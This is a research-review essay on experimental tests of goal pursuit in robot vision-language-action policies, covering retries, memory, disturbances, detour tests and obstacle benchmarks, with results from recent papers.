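In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) used a cheap desktop arm whose loose joints and weak motors make failed grasps common. A simulated arm, by contrast, goes almost exactly where the policy sends it. They trained π0.5, SmolVLA, Wall-X and ACT, an imitation-learning policy without a vision-language model, on 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting blocks by color, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. Each policy attempted each task 20 times, for 320 episodes in total.

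| Policy | Recoveries | Rate (%) | 95% interval (%) | Failed episodes with a repetition loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8 of 26 | 31 | 17–50 | 32 of 35 |
| Wall-X | 8 of 39 | 21 | 11–36 | 39 of 39 |
| ACT | 2 of 31 | 6 | 2–21 | 49 of 53 |
| SmolVLA | 1 of 31 | 3 | 1–16 | 51 of 54 |

*Counts from Yu and Qiu. The intervals are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples, and treat all opportunities as independent.*

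The intervals for the recovery rates of π0.5 and ACT overlap slightly, but a difference this large would be unlikely if the true rates were equal. Most of the difference comes from packing, where π0.5 recovered in 6 of 12 cases and ACT in none of 17. In color sorting, π0.5 recovered in none of 8 cases.

The recovery rates also depend on what counts as an opportunity. Yu and Qiu define the denominator as all failure events during the evaluation. But they list only seven opportunities for ACT in color sorting, where it failed all 20 episodes, so they must have left some failures out. If every failed episode counted as one missed opportunity, and every recovered episode ended in success, π0.5 would have recovered in 8 of 43 cases and ACT in 2 of 55. π0.5 would still have the higher rate, but both rates would drop by about 40 percent.

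Repetition loops occurred in more than 90 percent of failed trials for every policy, but they weren't necessarily the main cause of that many failures. Yu and Qiu say they assigned each failed trial a single main cause, but the shares they report add up to 300 percent for ACT and 243 percent for π0.5, so they must have marked several problems per trial.

Yu and Qiu define a loop as making no progress, so a second grasp counts as a recovery if it works and as part of a loop if it misses again. This makes loops look more distinct from retries than they are. Their counts for loops and for unstable grasps are almost identical in nearly every task. Some of these loops may be sensible retries by an arm too imprecise to succeed.

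### Memory and a change of grasp

A policy that sees only the current image can't remember that a grasp failed, so its attempts can vary only by chance or because the scene has changed. Suppose a door opens in only one of two directions and nothing in the image shows which. After failing once, a policy that remembers the failure needs one more attempt, while a policy without memory that picks each direction half the time needs two more on average.

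*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.6 that receives several earlier images responds to a failure by changing the height of its grasp or trying to open a door in the other direction. *MemBodied* (Pala, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for a simulated battery task that requires information from earlier attempts. Without memory, π0 made a median of four further attempts and solved 8 of 20 episodes. With memory, it solved 20 of 23, usually within one further attempt. Its success rate over all 50 episodes rose from 16 to 40 percent.

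The policy without memory made more attempts than the policy with memory, so counting attempts as a sign of goal pursuit would have ranked the two the wrong way round. Memory doesn't prove that a policy has a goal either, because a policy can learn from demonstrations to switch direction after a failed pull. But memory allows a policy to change its method after a failure even when the image is the same, which a policy that starts fresh on each attempt can't do.

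### Telling a useful retry from a repetition loop

The success of the next grasp does not reliably show whether a robot chose its retry well or is stuck in a loop, since a loop can succeed by luck and a well-chosen retry can miss. Counting failures by a fixed rule is a first step. *VLCP* (2026) tests a system that rewrites its own control code during the task. The paper counts a failed grasp when the hand closes at the object without lifting it, and a recovery when a later attempt lifts it. By this rule, 55 of 75 episodes contained a failed grasp, and the robot recovered in 15 of those.

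The experimenter can then measure how the grasp changes between attempts, using the simulator's record of the gripper's position and angle relative to the object when it closes. Some variation comes from random noise, so the experimenter should run the policy many times from one saved state to see how much its grasps normally vary. A second grasp within this normal variation counts as a repetition, even if it succeeds.

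How a policy changes its next attempt should also depend on what went wrong. *VLCP* describes failed runs in which VLA-0, a VLA policy, kept grasping just behind the object. A useful retry would close the gripper further forward. If a cup had slipped because the hand held it too near the rim, the hand should go lower, and if the cup had tipped over, the wrist should turn. An experimenter could prepare equal numbers of all three failures and check whether the correction matches the cause. A policy that just grasps somewhere else after every failure would change its means in all three cases but make the right correction only by chance.

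None of these experiments measures whether a policy stops when retrying is futile. LIBERO-Recover admits only scenes in which success is still possible, so a policy that never gives up loses nothing. Suppose instead that an experimenter fixes the cup to the table in half of the episodes, with no visible difference, and that the policy can lift a loose cup in 70 percent of attempts. After three failures, the probability that the cup is loose is

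$$\frac{0.3^3}{1 + 0.3^3} \approx 0.026$$

or less than 3 percent, assuming independent attempts. A policy that pursued the cup on the shelf and had anything else to do would have good reason to stop by then. A policy without memory can't count its failures, so after the third it is no more likely to stop than after the first, unless the attempts have visibly changed the scene.

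## Experiments that disturb the robot while it works

An experimenter who moves a cup while the robot works controls what changes, by how much and when, and can set the same problem for every policy. Policies that drop the cup on their own rarely face the same problem, because the grasp can fail at any moment and the cup can land in different places.

Experimenters also need to control for skill by running episodes that start with the cup already in its new position. If a policy succeeds in, say, 60 percent of disturbed episodes and 62 percent of these controls, the disturbance itself did little harm.

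*CALVIN-MAX* (2026) compares how ten policies respond to the same change when it arrives mid-motion and when it arrives just before the affected instruction begins, with the same history and robot state in both cases. Changes in what the robot sees, such as the lighting or the camera position, reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they came mid-motion. One likely reason is that the robot had already done part of the job under normal conditions. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) reports that the timing of physical disturbances, such as a forced drop, made little difference to policies without a recovery aid.

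Disturbances of the same size can have different effects. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects that remain after an adversarial patch, an image pattern designed to mislead a policy, is removed. It compared the patch with three other disturbances: a random pattern covering the same part of the image, random errors of the same size in the robot's motions, and errors of the same size that always pushed in one direction. Every run resumed at the same point of the same episode, with the same number of steps left. After five disturbed action chunks on LIBERO-10, the policy went on to succeed in 36.2 percent of episodes with the adversarial patch and in 87.0 to 95.7 percent with the other disturbances. The patch had evidently left the robot in situations that were much harder to recover from.

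Resuming a run from exactly the same point proved difficult. Wu and colleagues found that LIBERO's standard saved state omits the gripper's internal command and some settings that determine where fixtures stand. A resumed run can therefore diverge from the original even if the experimenter changes nothing. Anyone who restarts a policy from saved states should first check that a resumed run matches the original when nothing is changed.

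### Small shifts around the moment of the grasp

In *Back to the Familiar Future*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) disturbed policies in LIBERO, mostly near the moment of the grasp. In each episode they moved the gripper sideways by 4 to 10 centimeters, moved an object by 1 to 6 centimeters, or tipped an object over. Every policy faced the same disturbances in the same scenes at the same times, in 120 episodes per suite.

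UD-VLA, the policy Shin and colleagues started from, succeeded in 91.3 percent of ordinary episodes and 56.3 percent of disturbed ones. It often recovers, but these disturbances reveal little about what it is pursuing. The object shifts are smaller than the 10-centimeter shift in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where π0.5 adjusted its reach even when it was reaching for the wrong object. Shin and colleagues also excluded missing objects and impossible instructions, so carrying on with the task was always the right response.

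UD-VLA first generates an image of how the scene should look a little later, then outputs motions that depend on that image. Shin and colleagues' recovery method, B2FF, makes the policy generate 12 such images in sequence before the robot moves. After a disturbance, a separately trained selector picks one of these images and holds it fixed for five action chunks.

With the same policy weights, this raised success after a disturbance from 56.3 to 74.0 percent. That was 12.3 points more than when the policy generated a new image from the disturbed scene. In these runs, the experimenters told the system when the disturbance had happened. When it had to detect the disturbance from the robot's own sensor readings, success was 64.4 percent. On a real robot, where the experimenters shifted the gripper or the target, B2FF succeeded in 55 of 90 trials (61.1 percent).

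The generated image has part of what Okasha looks for in an internal representation of a goal, since replacing the image changes what the robot does. But the image shows the scene only a short time ahead, usually before the task is finished, and UD-VLA on its own generates a new image with every chunk. In B2FF, the selector is the component that keeps a target after the disturbance.

### How a policy without memory chases a moved cup

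Suppose someone slides the cup 20 centimeters to the left while the robot's hand is approaching it. The policy finishes its current action chunk, and the next image shows the cup farther left. The policy then outputs the motion it has learned for those positions of the hand and cup, and the arm turns toward the cup.

A policy that receives only the current image has no record of where the cup was before, so it can't detect the change and revise its plan in response, as an observer might think it did. The rule "move the hand toward the cup in the image" would also make the hand follow the cup, and that rule doesn't represent the goal of a cup on a shelf.

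For any policy that uses only its current inputs, the chance of success depends on the present state of the scene and the robot, however that state came about:

$$P(\text{success}\mid s_t, h_t) = P(\text{success}\mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the physical state at time $t$ and $h_t$ is everything that happened before. The equation assumes that the policy is about to start a new action chunk and that the number of remaining steps is fixed.

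The experimenter can test the memoryless explanation by saving the state just after moving the cup, then starting new episodes from it with the same number of steps left. A memoryless policy should succeed equally often in the new episodes and the interrupted ones. If it does, the experimenter could have learned just as much by starting with the cup in the new position. A reliable difference would mean that the policy carries something over from before the disturbance, even if it is only the unfinished part of an action chunk.

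A policy without memory can still pursue a goal, like the chess program that sees only the current position. Chasing a moved cup is weak evidence because a goal and the simple rule both predict it. Other disturbances separate the two, and some also show whether the policy uses memory:

| Disturbance | Simple rule: move toward the cup in the image | Reaction to the whole image and the instruction | The same, with memory of earlier images |
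|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the cup in full view | Follows the cup | Follows the cup | Follows the cup |
| The instruction asks for any container, and someone takes the cup away | Has nothing to move toward | Takes another container | Takes another container |
| Someone puts the cup in one of two identical drawers and closes both | Has nothing to move toward | Has to guess the drawer | Opens the right drawer |

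*What three kinds of policy should do, assuming that each has the necessary skill.*

### Undoing work that the robot has finished

A person can also undo progress that the robot has already made. In *PRTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this on real robots with a policy of the same name. In a block-placing task, a person moved the block before the robot grasped it, took it away during transport and returned it to the pickup area, or moved it back after the robot had placed it correctly and the arm was on its way home. In another task, a person moved one gear back to its original position after the robot had assembled three.

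PRTS consistently recovered and completed the task again. π0 largely ignored the changes and carried on with the next phase. π0.5 could follow a moved object or retry its current step, but often failed to start again after someone undid a finished or nearly finished task. Zhang and colleagues ran about five trials per task, which they call "qualitative stress tests", and report no success rates.

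One of Russell's marks of goal-directed activity is that it stops when the goal is reached and otherwise usually continues. A robot that starts again after someone has undone its work fits this description. Standard LIBERO episodes end too early to show this behavior.

But the fresh-start explanation predicts the same behavior. With the block back in its original place and the arm almost back at its starting position, the scene looks much like the start of an ordinary episode. PRTS receives only the current camera images and joint positions, so it has no record of having finished and may be doing the task as if for the first time.

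π0.5's failure is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues write that it often treats the task as completed, but π0.5 in its usual form has no memory of completing it either. Something in its current inputs must be responsible, and the arm's pose is an obvious candidate. In successful demonstrations, an arm on its way home has always finished its task, so π0.5 may have learned to keep going home from such a pose without checking the block. Peng and colleagues suggested a similar cause for robots that carry nothing to the goal. An experimenter could check whether the pose is to blame by starting new episodes with the block in its original place and the arm at various points on its way home.

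The gear task could provide better evidence than the block task, depending on which gear the person moves. If the demonstrations always insert the gears in the same order, moving the last one back recreates a scene from every demonstration, while moving only the first one back creates a scene that none of them contain. If the robot then reinserted only that first gear, it would be hard to explain its behavior as restarting the task or copying a demonstrated sequence.

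Zhang and colleagues credit the recoveries to their training method. In addition to imitating motions, the network learns to score how close a situation and an action are to fulfilling the instruction. In a demonstration of length $T$, the moment $t$ gets a weight proportional to $\gamma^{T-t}$, with $\gamma = 0.995$. A moment 100 steps before the end therefore gets about 61 percent of the final moment's weight, and one 400 steps before the end gets about 13 percent. They prove that the ideal score satisfies

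$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(\ell) = \log Q_\ell(s,a) + C(\ell)$$

where $\phi$ encodes the situation $s$ and the action $a$, $\psi$ encodes the instruction $\ell$, and $C$ depends only on the instruction. $Q_\ell$ is the discounted probability of reaching the instructed end state if the robot continues as the demonstrators did.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the score with a demonstration of packing shoes, which belongs to a set of tasks the network had not trained on. With the correct instruction, the score rose from 0.28 at the start to 0.57 near the end. With an instruction that named absent objects, it stayed between 0.04 and 0.20. The network seems to contain a measure of progress toward the instructed end state, though one demonstration is little evidence.

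The scoring task shapes PRTS's network during the first stage of training, and an added action head then learns by imitation, so PRTS doesn't choose its motions by comparing their scores. A copy trained without the scoring task did worse on several simulated tests, including one where the arm started in an unusual pose. The copy succeeded in 56.1 percent of those episodes and PRTS in 72.4 percent. But the trials with human interference compared PRTS with π0 and π0.5, which differ from PRTS in other ways too, so we can't tell from those trials whether the scoring task caused the recoveries.

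### When another object will do

In the PRTS trials, the person's interference never changed which object the robot had to handle or where it had to put it. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) includes two tasks in which the correct object or destination changes during the task.

Their system, Pigey, uses a general-purpose AI model, Claude Opus 4.7 in the real-robot trials, to direct the robot one step at a time. For each step, the model calls either π0.5 or a grasp planner, then checks the result before it continues. Galanti and colleagues compared Pigey with π0.5 alone and with TiPToP, a planner that works out the whole movement at the start and carries it out without looking again. Four tasks involved a disturbance:

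| Instruction | Disturbance | π0.5 alone | TiPToP | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the tape | The tape moves during the reach | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Pick up a container | The chosen container disappears when the robot touches it | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Put the doll on an empty plate, or in an empty bowl if no plate is empty | Something lands on the empty plate during placement | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Put the doll in the green bowl | The bowl moves after the robot lets go of the doll | 0 | 0 | 5 |

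*Successes in five trials each, from Galanti and colleagues.*

The instruction asks for any container, so when someone takes one away, a robot that pursues the described end state should take another. A robot that tracks one object would follow the removed container or stop. In the plate task, the doll remains the right object, but its proper destination changes. A robot that still put the doll on the plate would be persistent, but it would no longer be following the instruction.

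π0.5's five failures in the plate task probably have little to do with the disturbance. In another task, the robot had to put the doll in a cup if the cup was empty and otherwise in a basket. Nothing changed during these trials, and π0.5 still failed all five. Without Pigey, it made almost the same motion across several differently worded requests in the same scene, so it may not have understood the condition at all. TiPToP succeeded in all five trials of the undisturbed task and in none when the plate filled up midway. For TiPToP, the disturbance is therefore the likely cause of failure, which is what one would expect from a system that doesn't look again.

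Pigey's success is evidence about the whole system rather than about π0.5. The AI model keeps a record of its actions and gets a new list of visible objects before it retries a grasp, and a sensor in the gripper reports whether the hand is empty. The developers also gave the model written instructions on when to retry and on distinguishing requests for one matching object from requests for all of them, so some of the recovery comes from a rule they wrote.

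A VLA policy without memory could in principle also pass these two tasks, because the next image after the container disappears shows the remaining containers, and the instruction still applies. Success would rule out that the policy merely follows a particular object, but not that it reacts to the whole image and the instruction. As the number of different substitutions grows, a list of reactions that describes the policy must get longer, while "a container in the hand" remains a short description of the goal. Under Orseau and colleagues' comparison, a policy that handled many such cases would look increasingly like an agent.

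Galanti and colleagues ran only four tasks of this kind, with 20 trials per system. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 38 to 96 percent. They matched the starting scenes, but the disturbances are harder to match because the container has to disappear on contact, and each system reaches it at a different moment and angle.

### Changes that the current image doesn't show

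An experimenter can rule out a reaction to the current image by removing information that the robot needs from that image. *HeLM* (2026) expresses this condition as

$$P(s_t\mid o_t,\ell) \neq P(s_t\mid o_{0:t},\ell)$$

where $o_t$ is the current image and $o_{0:t}$ stands for all the images so far. When the two sides differ, earlier images contain information about the scene that the current one lacks. A policy without memory then can't distinguish two situations that look the same but call for different actions.

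Torne and colleagues tested π0.6 without memory on tasks of this kind. When an object was hidden in one of four drawers, the policy opened the right one in 25 percent of attempts. It correctly decided whether to add another scoop of coffee in 50 percent. Both rates match chance. *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports that a real robot whose policy has memory succeeded in 75.0 percent of attempts at a shell game and 78.3 percent of attempts to pick up a toy a set number of times. A version without memory largely failed when the image didn't show how far the task had progressed.

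In most of the 90 simulated tasks in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a cue disappears before or during the action that depends on it. A policy may fail such a task because it can't perform the movement, so ten tasks keep the relevant information visible as a control. In RoboTwin-MeM, a set of tasks introduced in *EventVLA* (2026), the crucial evidence appears briefly while the robot is working and then vanishes, which is closer to a mid-episode disturbance.

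A policy may succeed at a memory task without using its memory, by relying on some other regularity in the demonstrations. *μVLA* (2026) tests for this by replacing the contents of the policy's memory with random noise. On a task that requires the robot to remember a color, the success rate fell from 94 to 9 percent. The noise might also have disrupted the policy in other ways, so a more convincing test would be to insert the memory from an episode with a different color. If the robot then chose that color, the memory must have determined the choice.

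Memory alone doesn't show that a robot has a goal, because the robot could habitually return to wherever it last saw something move. A stronger test would combine a hidden change with a choice between objects. A person puts a cup in the left drawer and a bowl in the right one, lets the robot start reaching, then swaps the two in full view and closes both drawers. A robot told to fetch the cup should open the right drawer, and one told to fetch the bowl should open the left. The final image is the same in both cases, and the drawer that first held the requested object is the wrong choice in each.

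## Obstacles, detours and alternative means

An obstacle changes how the robot can reach the cup, whereas moving or hiding the cup changes where the robot has to go. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings move straight toward a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they stay pressed against it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds some other way. James concluded that the filings' path is fixed, while for Romeo the end is fixed and "the path may be modified indefinitely".

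If the cup is moved, a policy that only moves toward the cup in the image will follow it as well as a policy with a goal would. But a box in front of the cup should stop the policy that only moves toward it.

### Detour tests in animals

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler put food behind a wire fence and watched how chimpanzees, dogs and chickens tried to reach it. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) reports that the chimpanzees and dogs usually went around the fence, while the chickens often tried to go straight through it. Köhler wanted to know whether an animal had worked out the route before it moved, so he looked at the shape of its path. One continuous run around the fence suggested that it had, while zigzagging in front of the fence until the food came into open view suggested that it had found the route by luck.

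Detours are difficult partly because the animal must move away from something it wants. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* recounts that when the food lay directly behind the fence, Köhler's dog kept pushing against the wire. The later transparent-cylinder task focuses on this difficulty. The food sits in the middle of a tube with open ends. The animal first learns to reach in from the side of an opaque tube, then gets a transparent one. Since it already knows the way in, researchers usually interpret a bump against the front as a failure to inhibit the direct reach. Köhler's fence is better suited to testing whether an animal can find a route, at least on its first attempt.

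After many attempts, a detour can become a habit. Kabadayi and colleagues cite Edward Thorndike's finding that chickens that had taken a detour 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut he then offered. A good test therefore also includes later trials without the barrier.

A detour doesn't require an internal picture of the goal either. In one experiment, chickens saw their goal through a barrier, then had to turn away from it and choose among four compartments, two of which led to the goal. Kabadayi and colleagues describe a replication with robots that had no stored map and no record of the goal's position. Of 24 robots, 22 chose a correct compartment, compared with the 12 expected from guessing.

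### A detour score for a robot arm

To apply the test to an arm, an experimenter can run the same task with and without a barrier and calculate

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{detour}}/N_{\text{blocked}}}{n_{\text{success}}/N_{\text{open}}}$$

$N_{\text{open}}$ is the number of episodes without a barrier, and $n_{\text{success}}$ is the number of those that succeed. $N_{\text{blocked}}$ is the number of episodes with the direct path blocked, and $n_{\text{detour}}$ is the number of those that succeed in which the hand first moved away from the target and the robot hit nothing. Dividing by the success rate without a barrier corrects for skill.

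As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a policy fetches the cup in 80 of 100 open episodes and 50 of 100 blocked ones. In 22 of the 50, the arm hits the barrier on the way. In another 4 it slips past without ever moving away from the cup, perhaps because the barrier stood slightly off its path. That leaves 24 detours, so

$$D = \frac{24/100}{80/100} = 0.30$$

Simply dividing the two success rates would give 0.63, and most of the difference comes from collisions.

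The barrier has to be large enough to force the hand to move away from the cup at some stage. Suppose the hand, treated as a point, starts 40 centimeters from the cup, and a flat panel stands halfway between them. If the panel extends 15 centimeters to one side, the hand can pass that edge while getting steadily closer to the cup. To force a detour, the panel must extend more than about 35 centimeters in every direction the hand could take, including upward, so that its edges are farther from the cup than the hand's starting position. A U-shaped barrier around the starting position is stricter, because the hand has to back out or rise before it can approach. An arm that always rises before reaching would clear a low barrier without responding to it, so the experimenter should check for the same movement in episodes without a barrier.

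### Obstacles in SafeLIBERO

Nobody appears to have published a detour test of this kind for a VLA policy on a robot arm. The nearest substitutes are collision benchmarks, in which researchers put everyday objects in the robot's way and record whether it touches them.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, introduced the most widely used one, SafeLIBERO. They took 16 LIBERO tasks and made two versions of each, one with an obstacle near the target (Level I) and one with an obstacle across the path (Level II). Each version has 50 episodes with varied object positions, for 1,600 in total. A collision doesn't end the episode, so the robot can hit something and still succeed. They tested π0.5 by itself and with AEGIS, a safety layer that modifies its motions:

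| Suite | π0.5: no collision | π0.5: success | With AEGIS: no collision | With AEGIS: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| Object | 18.0 | 57.5 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| Goal | 20.0 | 60.0 | 76.5 | 82.8 |
| Long | 16.5 | 54.3 | 59.8 | 46.3 |

*Percentage of SafeLIBERO episodes, from Hu and colleagues.*

On average, π0.5 succeeded in 57.8 percent of episodes but avoided collisions in only 17.1 percent. At least 40.7 percent of all episodes must therefore have combined a success with a collision, which is about 70 percent of the successes. OpenVLA-OFT did worse, with 6.0 to 19.5 percent of episodes free of collisions, depending on the suite. (The paper's overall figure of 5.7 percent can't be right, since it is lower than the figure for every suite.)

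These rates imply a detour score of at most about 0.18 for π0.5, because it can't have made a clean detour in more than 17.1 percent of episodes and it succeeds in about 97 percent of ordinary LIBERO episodes. The limit is approximate because SafeLIBERO uses only some of the LIBERO tasks. Some of the collisions were also hard to avoid. *DetAug* (O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis, 2026) left out about a fifth of the benchmark because every grasp or placement in the training data would have hit an obstacle.

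Two later papers provide more of the data a detour score needs. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports a "safe-success" rate, the share of episodes that succeed without a collision, and adds obstacles that move during the episode. *VLA-Stem* (2026) runs each task with no obstacle, a stationary obstacle and a moving one, so the runs with no obstacle can serve as the baseline. When the obstacle moves, waiting can be better than going around, and one of the comparison policies in *VLA-Stem* learns to wait. A detour score suits only stationary obstacles because it would miss sensible waiting.

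### Detours from a safety layer

With AEGIS, the arm avoids far more obstacles, but the avoidance doesn't come from π0.5. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, depth cameras locate it, and the software encloses the object and the gripper in ellipsoids. At every step, AEGIS then replaces the policy's command $u_{\text{vla}}$ with the closest command that keeps the gripper from approaching too fast:

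$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{vla}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h \ge -10\,h$$

where $h$ is the distance between the ellipsoids and $\dot h$ its rate of change. At a distance of 1 centimeter, the gripper may approach at no more than 10 centimeters per second, and at zero distance it may not approach at all.

This formula does not include the cup. AEGIS removes the part of a motion that leads too quickly toward the obstacle and leaves the sideways part. If the policy steers straight at the obstacle, little motion remains and the arm can stall. If the hand slides past, the policy has to steer toward the cup again from the hand's new position. A completed detour with AEGIS is therefore some evidence that π0.5 can recover from being pushed off course, but not that it can find a way around the obstacle.

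Sometimes the policy can't recover after avoiding an obstacle. In the Long suite, AEGIS reduced the success rate from 54.3 to 46.3 percent. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can bring the arm into unfamiliar positions, such as unusual heights, from which the policy behaves erratically. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) gives a similar example in which an obstacle blocked π0.5's usual path. Directly correcting the motion prevented the collision, but the arm ended up in an unfamiliar position and the episode timed out.

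AEGIS also protects only the gripper, as *VLPSA* (2026) points out, so the rest of the arm or a carried object can still hit something.

O'Mahoney and colleagues tested larger detours on a real arm, using small networks rather than VLA policies. They trained the networks on demonstrations without obstacles, then placed cups, a tube, a jar or a rack in the way, with ten attempts for each. The robot succeeded in 30 percent of attempts with AEGIS and 87.5 percent with their own method, DetAug.

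DetAug bends the middle part of each demonstrated movement into random arcs and leaves the grasp and release unchanged. The network learns to produce an arc of any requested shape. On the real arm, the software generates eight candidate movements each time it replans, calculates how far each would cut into the obstacle, and executes the one that would cut in least. The network's training includes detours but no obstacles, so a high detour score for this robot would mostly reflect the separate calculation used to choose among the candidates.

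In other systems, a planner chooses the whole route. The system in *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) locates the obstacles and plans a path around them before the arm moves. To find out what a policy contributes to these detours, an experimenter has to run it with the safety layer and the planner switched off.

### Detours learned from demonstrations

Even a detour that the policy produces unaided may be copied from its training demonstrations. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight VLA policies on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. People specified only a few key poses for each task, and the motion planner CuRobo calculated the paths around the obstacles. In this benchmark, any collision ends the episode as a failure.

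With stationary obstacles on the table, π0.5 succeeded in 58.0 percent of episodes, collided in 2.7 percent, and failed without a collision in nearly 40 percent. In the failures without a collision, the arm often stopped, wavered until time ran out, moved into a position it couldn't get out of, or picked up the wrong object. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 65.3 percent of these episodes and π0 in only 0.7 percent, although it had trained on the same demonstrations.

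Cui and colleagues also tested two of the policies without this training:

| Training | π0.5: success | π0.5: collision | OpenVLA-OFT: success | OpenVLA-OFT: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these tasks | 0.7 | 75.7 | 0.0 | 80.3 |
| Demonstrations without obstacles | 18.7 | 60.3 | 10.7 | 64.0 |
| 500 planned demonstrations per task | 51.3 | 10.0 | 42.7 | 11.7 |

*Percentage of episodes. The last row comes from tasks with unfamiliar objects held in a human hand, and the other rows may cover a different mix of tasks.*

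Learning the task without obstacles reduced collisions only a little, and most of the avoidance seems to have come from the planner's demonstrations. If pursuing the end state were enough to produce detours, the middle row should show fewer collisions. These collisions don't prove that the policy has no goal, because it might pursue the end state without registering that a bottle is solid or that touching it counts as a failure.

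The trained policies do more than replay fixed paths. π0.5 still succeeded in 56.7 percent of episodes when the obstacles had shapes that were not in the training data. Cui and colleagues also removed the obstacles, much as Thorndike opened a shortcut for his chickens, and π0.5 went straight to the target instead of repeating the curved path. The detour evidently depended on the obstacle, although they illustrate this result without giving counts, and their training data presumably included direct movements from other tasks.

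Either a goal or a learned reaction to objects in the way would explain all of this. To help separate the two, an experimenter could use a barrier that requires a kind of route missing from the demonstrations, such as backing out of a U-shaped enclosure before approaching the target.

*InfraVLA* (2026) comes closer to showing an undemonstrated detour, though with a walking robot. The demonstrations for the task contained no obstacle avoidance. In one run, the experimenters put a bin between the robot and a traffic cone, and in another they put two warning signs in front of a plant. Both times the robot walked around the obstacle to the object it had been told to reach. *InfraVLA* attributes the avoidance to the policy's earlier pretraining, where it may have copied similar movements. Two successful runs are little evidence of how reliable the avoidance is.

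### Pushing the obstacle aside

In a real-robot trial by Cui and colleagues, π0 had to put a blue bowl on a white plate, with a fragile bottle between them. The arm took the direct path and knocked the bottle over. With a safety layer added, it went around the bottle. Hu and colleagues likewise saw a real arm controlled by π0.5 run straight into obstacles.

A policy can hit the obstacle and still succeed. If the bowl reaches the plate, On(bowl, plate) is true whether the bottle is standing, lying down or broken. The user may care more about the bottle than the bowl, but neither the instruction nor the success predicate mentions the bottle. Training that rewards only success doesn't discourage hitting the bottle unless the collision interferes with the task. For example, Hu and colleagues report that knocked-over obstacles could hide the target, which contributed to π0.5's failures.

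Policies can also cause smaller disturbances without a major collision. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) records how often policies move an uninvolved object by more than 5 millimeters. For GR00T N1.6, the rate was 12 percent in LIBERO-Spatial and 2 percent in LIBERO-Object.

An arm that moves a box aside before reaching for the cup has changed its means, which could be as good a sign of a goal as a detour. The detour score counts this as zero, the same as when an arm sweeps through the box on its way to the cup and may not have responded to the box at all. Experimenters should therefore record deliberate clearing separately, for example when the hand moves the box, lets go of it and only then reaches for the cup. The hardest scenes in LIBERO-Recover require such clearing, and π0 rarely managed it.

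Whether it is acceptable for a robot to clear an obstacle out of its way depends on the obstacle. An experimenter could put a sponge in the way in half the episodes and a full glass of water in the other half, with the same space around each. Most users wouldn't mind if the robot pushed the sponge aside, but they would want it to go around the glass.

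## Comparisons of training methods, and retries seen outside controlled tests

A robot that pushes a sponge out of its way may be copying a demonstrator, or it may have learned through trial and error that pushing sponges leads to reward. If fine-tuning with reinforcement learning produces more retries and detours than imitation learning does, part of what looks like goal pursuit comes from the training method.

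### OpenVLA trained both ways

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu and colleagues trained one copy of OpenVLA by imitation and another by reinforcement learning (RL), then gave both the same tests. A simulated arm had to put an object on a yellow plate. The imitation copy learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, after which more demonstrations stopped helping. The RL copy practiced with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that estimates whether each motion led to more reward than expected and adjusts that motion's probability accordingly, in small steps. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it.

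In the test closest to a moved cup, software shifted the object to a random new position at the fifth step of the episode:

| Condition | Imitation | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Object and plate start outside the training area | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Arm starts in a random pose | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moves at step 5 | 28.6 | 74.5 |

*Success rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds, from Liu and colleagues.*

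When the object moves, the imitation copy keeps 37 percent of its undisturbed success rate and the PPO copy keeps 79 percent. Some of this difference could reflect skill at reaching unusual positions. The second row is a strict control for that skill, and relative to the success rates in that row, the PPO copy still keeps far more than the imitation copy, 92 percent compared with 50 percent.

Without memory, neither copy can detect that the object has jumped. Episodes with a random starting pose present a similar problem without any disturbance, and the gap there is about the same size. PPO seems to have made the policy competent from more combinations of arm and object positions. That is plasticity in Nagel's sense, but it doesn't require the policy to respond to the interruption.

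The imitation copy also had trouble after reaching the moved object. It grasped the object in 57.3 percent of these episodes, and only half of those grasps led to a placement, compared with 85 percent of grasps without the disturbance.

PPO made the policy more robust to changes in where things are and how the arm has to move, but not to visual distraction. When Liu and colleagues overlaid strong distracting textures on the object, plate and arm, the policy trained by imitation kept 71 percent of its undisturbed success rate and the one trained with PPO kept 67 percent.

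There is much less evidence on retries after failed grasps. Liu and colleagues show an example in which the PPO copy recovers from a failed grasp while the imitation copy continues despite the failure. In another, the imitation copy enters a repetition loop, trying again and again to grasp an unfamiliar object it is already holding. They don't count how often either behavior occurs.

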